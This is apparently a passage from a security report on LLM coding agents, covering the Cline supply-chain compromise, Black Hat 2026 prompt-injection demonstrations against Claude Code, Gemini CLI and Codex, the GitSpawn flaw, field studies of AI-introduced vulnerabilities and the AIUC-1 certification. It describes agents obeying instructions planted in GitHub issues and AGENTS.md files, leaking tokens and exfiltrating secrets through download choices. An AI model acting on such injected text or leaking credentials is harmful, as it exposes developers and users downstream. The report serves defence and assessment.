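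On GitHub, the agent could read the code and edit issues but not change the code. However, its workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run commands in the agent's workflow could replace files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would load them while it had access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for Cline's main releases.

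Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, but received no substantive reply. The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes with high confidence that an unknown person found Khan's public test repository and took Cline's credentials on 27 January. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

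On 9 February, Adnan Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then began replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but an added installation script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

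Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, people and machines had downloaded the unauthorised one roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's count in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs considers the overall impact low (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack did little harm only because the attacker chose a harmless payload.

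Cline has abandoned AI triage, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing. It says that giving shell access to an agent that reads untrusted text on a build server is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The attack would not have worked this way if the agent had had no shell access or if the release workflow had not used the shared cache. Even after the theft, deleting the right token would have prevented the 17 February release.

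Meeting the ASVS would not have helped, since the attacker did not change Cline's program. The draft SSDF's tasks on separating environments and least privilege do apply, and a strict auditor could have faulted the shared cache. The standards lack a specific requirement that an agent that reads outsiders' text must not run commands on, or share storage with, any system that can reach publishing keys. The five-week silence is not evidence of a similar gap, because the SSDF already has a group of practices on responding to vulnerabilities. Cline also advertised SOC 2 compliance at the time.

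### Black Hat 2026: the vendors' own repositories

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with default settings. The vendors therefore could not blame a customer's configuration. The attacks were demonstrations, and they exposed API keys and GitHub tokens. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could start them.

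Anthropic needed three rounds of repairs. Claude Code put each shell command through 23 security checks, but one check treated a Git option as harmless text, although Git used it as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets through commands that needed no approval because they only read data. The last route used Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that Claude Code had approved in advance. The site publishes download counts, so an agent can pass information to an outsider through its choice of downloads. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* (2026) links CVE-2026-54316 to this last route and lists Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 as vulnerable.

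Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the parent process. Google rated the finding 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, and changed how the agent decides what to trust when nobody is there to approve its actions. PointGuard AI describes another weakness, CVE-2026-12537, in which a settings file in the project could run commands before the sandbox started. Version 0.39.1 fixed it.

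OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. In the first run, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md. In the second, Codex had more privileges and loaded that file as trusted rules. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs, and its documentation now describes AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Underhill warns that other projects with several runs in one workspace may still be vulnerable.

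A credential proxy would have been the best general control against key theft, and OWASP's draft AISVS nearly requires one from level 2. In the Codex case, comparing AGENTS.md with its approved version before the second run would also have been enough, but the draft requires such comparisons only for policies from a remote source.

A team that followed the draft SSDF could have been hit in all three ways, and the ASVS would again have been irrelevant. The team would have assessed the tool, confirmed that the copy was genuine and perhaps kept the vendor's default settings. The draft does not require teams to test an agent with hostile input, in the configuration they will use, before giving it any secrets, or to treat files written by an agent as untrusted until somebody has checked them.

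### Why build servers are a special risk

An agent on a build server can start whenever an outsider opens an issue, so an attacker can choose when to run it and try repeatedly. Usually nobody is there to approve its commands, whereas a developer who starts an agent on a laptop chooses the task and may notice if the agent does something odd. Build servers also hold publishing keys because they are used to publish software.

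Narrow permissions for the agent are necessary, but the Cline case shows that checking only the agent's own account is not enough. That account had read-only access to the code, which looked safe. An auditor would also have to examine the caches, folders and files that pass from the agent's job to other jobs.

An agent with excessive permissions can leak data even if no one steals a key. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a demonstration by Noma Security against GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on build servers. An outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent disclosed data from the organisation's private repositories. Under David C's rule on privileges, the agent would have had only the outsider's access, so it could not have opened the private repositories.

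Build servers are vulnerable even without coding agents. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a November 2026 campaign in which attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to look for projects they could modify. They took credentials from at least 1,835 repositories, mostly by making build servers run their script. They needed no coding agent, but they did need accounts with permission to change those projects. Adnan Khan points out that an agent with broad tool access gives outsiders an easier way in, since anyone can open an issue.

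### GitSpawn: code that ran without a malicious prompt

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security disclosed GitSpawn, eight findings in seven coding agents. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the report. All the findings involve a setting in a project's Git configuration that names a helper program. Coding agents routinely use Git to check which files have changed, and Git then starts the helper. The attack doesn't require the model to read any malicious text, so even a model that never obeyed injected instructions would give no protection.

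GitSpawn was a demonstration. The attack works only if the victim receives the project as a complete folder, for example in a ZIP file or on a shared drive, because an ordinary clone does not copy the setting. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* entry for OpenAI's Codex, the helper runs outside the sandbox, without an approval request and with the user's privileges. It can read, change or delete the user's files.

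The vendors' responses varied widely:

| Agent | Date of report | Position when Rosales published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first path | 26 June | Fix in 2.1.196 |
| Qwen Code | 7 July | No fix in 0.22.3 |
| Goose | 13 July | Fix in 1.44.0 (CVE-2026-72718) |
| Grok Build | 14 July | No fix in 1.0.13 |
| Claude Code, second path | 15 July | No fix in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes | 20 July | No fix in 0.21.0 (CVE-2026-71963) |
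| Codex | Not listed | Fix in 0.131.0 (CVE-2026-19592) |

The researcher Justin Steven had already described this weakness in 2022, and Git's developers regard the setting as a feature. That year Git added an optional protection against a related attack, but it did not stop this one in grith's test. Switching the setting off in each Git command stopped the attack, and grith found that Claude Code has done this since at least version 2.1.263.

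An application's compliance with the ASVS has no bearing on GitSpawn. The draft SSDF covers GitSpawn only through its general task on hardening developers' machines. Even testing against the draft AISVS could have missed the flaw. The AISVS draft requires a sandbox for each tool, and Codex had one for commands but collected the information from Git outside it. To cover the flaw, the requirement would have to apply the sandbox to every program the agent starts, from the moment someone opens a project.

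Attackers have already used project settings in a similar way. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository. When a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, the files would run a program that steals credentials. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

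Vendors advise developers to open only projects they trust, but this advice would not have protected developers who trusted Microsoft. Datadog Security Labs considers it hard or even impossible to judge whether a project is trustworthy. A project can run code through editor tasks, environment variables, MCP servers and several other routes, and a reviewer has to check them all because an attacker needs only one.

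### What case reports can and cannot establish

The Cline case is especially strong evidence that such an attack is possible, because the researcher and the company describe the same attack path even though the company had good reason to dispute it. Patches and CVEs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also confirm that Meged's findings were real.

Case reports are much less informative about how often such failures happen. Nobody has published how many projects let an agent read outsiders' issues while it has access to secrets, or how many attackers have tried to exploit such a setup. The public learned of the thefts at Nx and Cline because the thieves published new versions of the software. Someone who used a stolen key only to copy private code might never be noticed.

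Vulnerability counts cannot fill this gap because they do not measure attacks. According to the forum post *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs* (2026), Piotr Ryciak of the security firm Mindgard presented 37 vulnerabilities after auditing more than 15 coding tools. This is good evidence that specialists can find flaws in these products. In ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, Wiz reports one flaw affecting six coding assistants and no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

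CVE counts are an unreliable measure of how many flaws a vendor's products have. They can be too low or too high, and a vendor with more CVEs may just be more open about its flaws. Cursor took three days to fix a flaw that let a cloned project run commands before the developer had agreed to trust it, but then closed the report as "informative" and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. OpenAI published three CVEs for GitSpawn alone because it affected three of its products.

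*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let a marketplace lock a plugin to a reviewed version, but none checked that the code they fetched was that version. A team that chose only reviewed plugins could therefore still have run different code. Flaws shared this widely suggest that vendors make the same assumptions, so one well-written requirement could apply to many products.

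The firms that publish these reports often sell protection against the problems they describe. In the headline of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, grith treats Cline's download count as the number of victims, but one machine can download a package several times, and build servers download packages too. In its GitSpawn article, grith also credits its product with catching the attack in every agent listed, although it had tested the product with only one.

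Companies that suffer an attack, by contrast, have an incentive to play it down. Cline stresses the low impact of the attack it suffered, and it was wrong when it first said the stolen tokens no longer worked. Reports from organisations without a security product to sell are therefore useful, even if those organisations have their own views on the AI industry. AI Now, a research institute, found that attackers could run malicious code through Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents when people used them to check third-party code for security problems. A team using an agent to vet an unfamiliar package should therefore run the agent on an isolated machine that holds no keys.

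## Evidence from software already in use and from developer surveys

An experiment ends when the model submits its code, so it cannot measure how many flaws get past review and reach users. Some researchers therefore work backwards from vulnerabilities in released software, and others study developers' pull requests and chat conversations. This evidence is closer to ordinary practice, but researchers often can't tell which code an LLM wrote, which they need to know first.

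### Tracing a CVE back to a coding tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that coding tools introduced, with coverage from 1 May 2025. SSLab is a university research group on software security. Suppose the news site is open-source and someone reports that its picture function lets visitors read files outside the picture folder. The Vibe Security Radar would trace the flaw as follows:

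1. It collects published advisories from several vulnerability databases, including the one for the news site.
2. It looks for the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the flaw. Here, that commit replaced `send_file` with `send_from_directory`.
3. It runs `git blame`, a command that lists the last commit to change each line of a file. This leads from the faulty `send_file` line to the commit that added it.
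4. It checks that older commit for signs of any of 40 coding tools, such as a co-author line in the commit message or a bot's email address. It ignores ordinary bots, such as those that update dependencies.
5. An LLM studies the fix to establish the cause of the flaw, then judges whether the older commit really introduced it or merely touched the same file.

The last step starts with a screening that Georgia Tech SSLab says is about 80% precise, so roughly one in five cases that pass it is a false alarm. An LLM agent then searches the project's history for each remaining case, and the accuracy of the final list depends heavily on that agent.

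The project's latest count, to 24 March 2026, is 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six for January, 15 for February and 35 for March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 for 2025. Together these make 74, the total on 20 March, so the March figure covers only part of the month.

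Several recent entries involve access control, which models also handle badly in experiments. In the video application MyTube, a visitor without an account could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. In OpenClaw, one check compared senders' display names with a list of permitted senders. Senders can change their display names, so an attacker could pass the check by adopting a name on the list.

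### Undercounting, misattribution and the missing denominator

The Radar misses every tool that leaves no signature. Hanqing Zhao, its founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace and that some developers remove the signatures of other tools. OpenClaw relies heavily on vibe coding and has more than 300 security advisories, but Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

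Zhao estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. The estimate is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw, and nobody can check it yet. It also leaves out closed-source software and flaws that never received a public advisory. Of the 46,831 advisories the Radar scanned, only 24% had a fix it could examine.

Some of the 78 attributions may be wrong. `git blame` can point to a commit that only moved or reformatted a line. A signature applies to a whole commit, so a person may have typed the faulty line in a commit that an agent co-authored. Missing permission checks are even harder to trace, because there is no faulty line to look up. Claude Code appears most often in the list, but Zhao attributes this mostly to the fact that it always signs its commits. Ranking tools by CVE count would therefore penalise those that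 reliably sign their commits.

The cases are also not independent. OpenClaw alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 74 cases confirmed by 20 March, so the habits of one project's developers strongly influence the list.

The most serious problem is the denominator. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, and dividing it by the roughly 11,000 advisories with a fix gives 0.7%, but neither figure is the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. As Zhao explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the team could not detect AI involvement in the remaining cases, which does not mean that people wrote that code.

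Even a perfect count of AI-caused vulnerabilities would be hard to interpret without knowing how much code LLMs had written. Zhao says that Claude Code alone produced over 4% of public commits on GitHub in February 2026. Comparing that figure with the 0.7% doesn't show that generated code is unusually safe, because many advisories concern code that is years old, and most agent-written code has had little time to receive one. A fair comparison would follow human and AI commits from the same projects and months for the same length of time.

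The steep rise from January to March is poor evidence that generated code was getting worse, because it has other possible causes. Developers were using agents more, which adds both flaws and signatures. People were also searching harder for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that CVEs of all kinds ran well above forecasts early in the year, mostly because people had begun using AI tools to look for flaws.

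Coding agents also fix vulnerabilities, so a full account of how they affect security would need to count both the flaws they introduce and the ones they repair. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches for signatures of coding agents in the commits that fixed published vulnerabilities.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied how maintainers treat security-related work by agents. They started with 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in 2,807 GitHub repositories, nearly all in 2025. A search for words such as "token" and "injection" returned 2,598 candidates. The researchers read them all and kept the 1,293 that were about security, such as fixes, new login features and updates of vulnerable packages.

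Of the agents' pull requests that had been closed, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The security-related pull requests took a median of almost four hours to close, compared with under seven minutes for the rest. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more careful when an agent changes something sensitive.

The size of a change explains much of the difference in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests. When descriptions were 69 words or shorter, maintainers merged both kinds about equally often. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53.4% of the security-related pull requests and 60.2% of the others. Description length is a crude measure of a change's size, but the pattern is clear enough to cast doubt on the larger overall gap.

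Maintainers merged 79.2% of 634 security-related pull requests by human authors, a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than for AI agents. The human pull requests came from 198 repositories and the agents' from 520, and the comparison does not adjust for the size of the changes. Distrust of agents may explain some of the gap, but different projects and larger changes probably explain some of it too.

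The speed of some decisions is more worrying than the merge rates. Half of the security-related pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed within about four minutes, which leaves little time for an independent review on GitHub. These pull requests tended to have short descriptions, however, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening them.

Siddiq and colleagues studied reviewers' decisions, not the security of the code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined the code and found that agents' security patches often contained the same few weaknesses, including inefficient regular expressions, injection flaws and path traversal. Maintainers still merged many of these patches. When they rejected one, it was often for inactivity or missing tests rather than a clear technical fault. A longer review therefore does not guarantee that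 the reviewer will find the flaw.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports more reassuring results for agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in their projects. However, many pull requests don't change anything that affects security, and a net change of zero can also result from removing one flaw and adding another. Whether a pull request added or removed vulnerabilities did not affect its chances of acceptance, which again suggests that maintainers were deciding on other grounds.

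### Code from real conversations

Pull request data excludes developers who copy code from a chat window. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations that contained code, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. About three-quarters used versions of GPT-3.5, so the flaw rates are weak evidence about current models, though users' behaviour may have changed less since then.

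The researchers searched the code with OpenGrep, a static analysis tool, and used separate tools for regular expressions and invented packages. The results varied greatly by type of weakness:

| What the code did | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-length fingerprint | 264 conversations | 54 broke at least one security rule, often by using the outdated MD5 |
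| Used SQL | 970 conversations | 61 contained a possible injection flaw |
| Generated random numbers | 3,032 conversations | 17 cases of a weak generator in a security-sensitive role |
| Matched text with regular expressions | 1,203 expressions | 29.4% could let an attacker keep the program busy |
| Imported Python packages | 1,984 package names | 285 did not exist |
| Imported JavaScript packages | 606 package names | 21 did not exist |

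The figure for regular expressions is probably too high, because a slow expression is harmless if no attacker can supply its input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an SQL injection rate of 3.93%, but 61 of 970 is 6.3%. Both rates are low, which is consistent with experiments in which models usually protect database queries.

OpenGrep flagged code in only 1,562 of 48,391 conversations, or about 3%. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a second study of real conversations, combined scanners with manual inspection and found 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C#. Both results are far below the failure rates in benchmarks, probably because most requests to a chatbot involve no password, upload or database. OpenGrep's simple pattern rules also miss many flaws, so 3% is a minimum. It would be a mistake for a team to apply a benchmark rate to all its generated code, or the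 3% rate to its login page.

In the 1,214 English conversations with flagged code, users asked only six follow-up questions about secure coding. Most users wanted more code or a bug fixed. A software model classified the questions, so the exact number is uncertain, but security would still be a rare topic even if the count were far off.

In the conversations about invented packages that the researchers checked, no English-speaking user suspected that the package might not exist. These users typically kept asking about the resulting errors, and ChatGPT never suggested the real cause. If an attacker registered the package's name, the error would disappear, and a user in that position would probably welcome the change.

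About three-quarters of the invented Python names appeared only once in the collection. This is consistent with the earlier finding that identical prompts often produce the same invented name, because real users ask different questions. An attacker would therefore have to concentrate on common questions.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also sent some of the old prompts to five newer models and concluded that these models invent fewer packages. Their numbers support this only weakly. The share of invented names fell from 14.4% to 11.7% in Python but rose from 3.5% to 6.5% in JavaScript, and the researchers used only prompts that had previously led to vulnerable code. The AI company Cohere, which made two of the newer models, donated about $1,000 of computing credits for these tests but had no role in the design or analysis.

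Users had also pasted real credentials into 84 of the conversations. There were 34 distinct keys, some of which still worked at the time of the study. That is a tiny share of the conversations, but a search for known patterns will miss many keys.

### Comparing human and generated code in the same projects

The best field evidence would compare human and generated code that does similar work in the same project. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing code probably written by an LLM with matched human code from real projects. The differences in security depended on the programming language, and neither group was safer in every language. Commits with AI involvement were smaller but needed more changes later.

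Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and the technology company Tencent, built a detector that identifies AI-generated code from the code itself, without relying on signatures. In *AI Code in the Wild*, they applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Some types of weakness were overrepresented in code the detector attributed to AI, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. A plausible explanation is that developers on different projects used the same models. This repetition also concerns Zhao, because an attacker who finds one such flaw can search thousands of projects for it.

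Wang and colleagues took the human examples in their detector's test set from 2008 to 2010 to be sure that they contained no generated code. The AI examples came from modern models, so a detector could do well on this test partly by distinguishing old code from new, and could then mistake a modern programmer's work for an LLM's.

Wang and colleagues also found that developers used AI mostly for tests, documentation and routine connecting code, and wrote most core logic and security-critical settings themselves. Simple comparisons of generated and human code are therefore misleading, since generated code could have fewer vulnerabilities just because developers used it for safer tasks. Their data end in 2025, and developers have since given agents larger tasks.

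*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) identifies the same gap in the research. Repository studies are realistic but do not compare each piece of generated code with a human version of the same function, and the studies that make this comparison are still small. Companies are better placed to fill the gap because they can record which tool wrote each change and link that change to later security findings. OWASP asks for such a comparison at level 3 of its draft appendix, but a company has little incentive to publish an unflattering result.

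### What surveys add

Repositories rarely record whether anyone read the code carefully, so researchers also use surveys. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly all security leaders worried about AI-generated code and a third still relied on manual review before launch. It is unclear whether relying on manual review is a weakness. OWASP's draft appendix requires human review of generated code even at its lowest level, so a company that still reviews code manually may be doing better than one that has stopped.

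Security leaders may also know their company's policy without knowing what developers do under a deadline. Sonar's figure on how many developers consistently check generated code is closer to daily practice, but people tend to overstate their own diligence. These figures also don't show how many organisations have written rules for generated code, or whether developers follow them. Researchers could get better evidence by asking developers about the last generated change they merged and comparing their answers with the project's records.

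### Whether OWASP now has the data it lacked

The field studies do not establish whether generated code is riskier than human-written code, so they do not supply the data that the OWASP Top 10 team lacked when it placed X03. The Radar has no usable denominator for calculating a rate, and the closest comparison of matched code found differences that vary by programming language.

Unlike OWASP's dataset, the Radar links vulnerabilities to the tools that probably introduced them. It shows that generated code has caused serious vulnerabilities in released software. The types of flaw also broadly match those in the experiments, and both include faulty access control and path traversal. This is enough reason to test generated code for these weaknesses, whether or not people make the same mistakes as often.

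There is much less field evidence about attacks on the development environment, because the theft of a developer's keys leaves no code to trace with `git blame`. The Radar's count could fall to zero even as such attacks became more common.

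## What independent audits of coding agents have tested

Attacks on the development environment leave few traces in published code, but auditors can look for the underlying weaknesses by examining a coding agent's permissions and deliberately attacking the agent. AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, uses both methods. On 22 July 2026, Lovable, which builds applications from plain-language descriptions, became the first coding tool to earn the certification. The code editor Cursor followed. Neither company's announcement included how often its agent failed a test.

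### One company in several roles

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025. In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares the standard to SOC 2 and predicts that insurance for AI agents, a market from which AIUC would profit, will be worth $500 billion by 2030.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also designs and prices insurance for certified agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. A licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission. Mindgard sells security testing for AI agents and promotes it in the same article.

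Insurers usually base prices on records of past losses, which barely exist for AI agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* describes AIUC's plan to help fill this gap with results from simulated attacks.

It is unclear who the insurance covers. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London, but Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification. A customer should ask to see the policy before assuming that the certificate includes insurance.

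### What AIUC-1 requires of a coding agent

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The text of the 15 July 2026 release accompanies *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Many of the release's 51 requirements, such as preventing offensive output, apply to any agent. Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a company should take and sometimes supplemental measures that it may take.

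In May, Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026) introduced a white paper, written with AIUC, on how the AIUC-1 framework had grown to cover coding agents. Lovable therefore helped present the certification it received two months later. In *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, Gustafsson (2026) counts 75 agent risks alongside the 51 requirements.

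Two requirements deal most directly with code. B010 requires safeguards to "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code." A008 requires safeguards to "detect and prevent leakage of secrets" in an agent's inputs, outputs, logs and stored credentials. The table shows how these and other requirements apply to the main weaknesses of LLM-assisted development.

| Weakness | Measures a company should take | Measures it may take |
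|---|---|---|
| Insecure generated code | Steer the agent towards safe database queries, established login libraries and permission checks (B010) | Do the same for input validation, session cookies and error messages (B010) |
| Invented or outdated packages | Check that suggested packages exist; avoid abandoned packages and open-ended version numbers (B010) | None specific to suggested packages |
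| Injected instructions | Test with attacks every quarter (B001); monitor for injection attempts (B002) | Scan rules files; watch for changed MCP tool definitions (B006) |
| Excessive permissions | Restrict the agent to approved services and tools (B006, D003) | Run the agent's code in a sandbox (B006); require human approval for sensitive actions (D003) |
| Weakened tests | None | None |
| Leaked secrets | Scan prompts for keys, keep keys out of generated code and store them securely (A008) | Remove keys from logs and conversation history (A008) |

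B010 goes further than the draft SSDF and the AISVS on generated code because it makes the vendor responsible for what the tool tends to write. B010 should make an agent more likely to use a placeholder in the news site's query, but it does not certify the finished site, which still needs testing against ASVS requirement 1.2.4.

The package check misses the most dangerous case, an invented package that an attacker has registered, because that package exists and so passes. B010 also mentions typosquatted packages, whose names imitate those of popular packages, but an invented name doesn't have to resemble any real one. OWASP's advice to distrust very new packages would offer better protection.

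Lovable (2026) lists sandboxed execution and human oversight among the subjects of the 51 requirements. AIUC's text describes both as measures that a company may take, so a certified agent does not necessarily have a sandbox or ask a person before doing anything sensitive. AIUC's scoping rules could make more measures compulsory for a particular agent, so a buyer needs to know which ones the vendor adopted.

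The total of 51 does not settle this, because it includes requirements that AIUC calls optional, such as one on mechanisms that let users pause or stop an agent.

### The audit of controls and the tests of behaviour

Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps to close them and then attacks the agent. An accredited firm then audits the evidence. Schellman (2026) confirms that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report.

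| | Audit of controls | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An accredited firm, Schellman in Cursor's case | AIUC |
| Subject | Policies, safeguards and evidence that the company uses them | What the agent does when someone attacks it or asks for something unsafe |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every quarter |
| What a pass cannot establish | That the safeguards withstand an attack | That the agent would withstand attacks outside the test |

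For example, an auditor can confirm that a company has a rule against uploading files to unknown addresses and has switched it on. Only a test can show whether a malicious comment on the news site's issue tracker gets the agent to upload the developer's keys by another route. An audit should also find problems that a test may miss, such as nobody receiving the alert when an upload is blocked.

The depth of the audit probably varies by subject. Sensiba, another audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, but in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

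### What Lovable and Cursor have disclosed

Lovable's announcement says policies, technical safeguards, working procedures and quarterly attacks by a third party support each requirement. It doesn't give the number of scenarios or any results, and it refers readers to a white paper for how Lovable meets the requirements.

Lovable's users have particular reason to want the results because 80% of the people who build applications with it are non-technical, according to The Next Web, so most could not spot a missing permission check themselves. Before the certification, the same outlet had published *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable did not say in either of its July announcements whether the audit examined that failure or the tests included similar ones.

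In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras says that Schellman reviewed Cursor's documented controls and validated the practices and implementations behind them. The behaviour tests covered Cursor's editor and its cloud agents. In some scenarios, a user asked for insecure code or the agent had an opportunity to expose a secret. Others tested whether the agent would run unsafe commands or delete data.

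Cursor passed after two rounds and "several thousand scenarios". Moras does not give the pass mark, the number of failures or the reason for the second round, which may have been a retest after repairs or a test of another part of the product. Prospective customers can request detailed results through Cursor's trust portal, but the public announcement does not contain enough information to compare Cursor with another agent.

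The evaluators tested a typical enterprise configuration, including rules and hooks, which are checks that an organisation can attach to an agent's actions. They also tested Auto-review, which assesses risky commands before they run. This is a fair test of what a large customer might use, but a developer who has not set up the same rules and hooks lacks some of the protection that passed the tests.

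An audit with several thousand scenarios may still test each risk only a few dozen times. If 3,000 scenarios were spread evenly over the 75 risks that Gustafsson mentions, each risk would get 40. An agent that fails 7.2% of the time on one of those risks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40, since 0.928^40 is about 0.05. A perfect score on that risk would therefore be compatible with a failure rate that is far too high for an agent with publishing keys. The 40 scenarios would provide even less information if they were similar to one another, and Mindgard explains that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many variants of the same types of attack.

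The type of attack matters at least as much as the number. Schellman says the scenarios come from real incidents, which makes them a sensible minimum, since attackers reuse methods that work. But resistance to reused attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts, as the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 showed. According to Mindgard, AIUC-1 testing typically includes people who try multi-step attacks. Moras does not say whether anyone changed their attacks on Cursor after the first ones failed.

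### When the model changes between tests

A coding agent can change considerably in three months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026, and its models have differed widely in their resistance to prompt injection. Replacing the model may therefore make an agent much easier or harder to hijack, even if the vendor's other safeguards stay the same.

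AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess the affected controls when the model version, system prompt, tools or permissions change. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve a change of model (E004), and the vendor must run internal tests before it deploys a change that needs approval (C002). These controls are useful, but the vendor does this testing itself. Until the next quarterly outside test, the independent evidence may concern a model that customers no longer use.

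Customers change the product too, for example when they connect another MCP server or give an agent access to a build server. AIUC says that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the agent safely. A team using Cursor still has to check which keys the agent can access.

Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period for an agent that fails a retest, and warns that the certificate could be at risk. Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

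Testing a finished product every three months is clearly better than relying on a model's safety report, because the same model can be much easier to hijack in one agent than in another. A yearly SOC 2 report may not cover the agent's behaviour at all.

### Whether the certificate deserves trust

Speed is a strong argument for AIUC-1. AIUC had published requirements for generated code while NIST was still working on its overlays. AIUC can also respond to a new type of attack in its next quarterly release. The full requirements are public, so outsiders can find faults such as the weak package check.

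The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies add the AIUC certification to their entries in its STAR registry of security assessments. BSI, the British standards body, also offers it to customers (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). This shows that companies want a credential for AI agents, but not that certified agents suffer fewer attacks. Establishing that would require comparing incidents at certified and uncertified vendors while accounting for differences in their products and customers.

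Zeltser considers AIUC-1 useful evidence that someone has tested agent-specific controls, but too new to have earned much credibility. One of his concerns is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which of its tools and data flows to include. A vendor could certify its editor and leave out a review bot that holds deployment keys. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, as in SOC 2, and audit firms that compete for repeat business have a reason not to be too strict.

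Zeltser worries most about AIUC's own incentives. In his summary, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Another concern is that AIUC, by Sigman's account, helps a company repair its safeguards and then judges whether they work.

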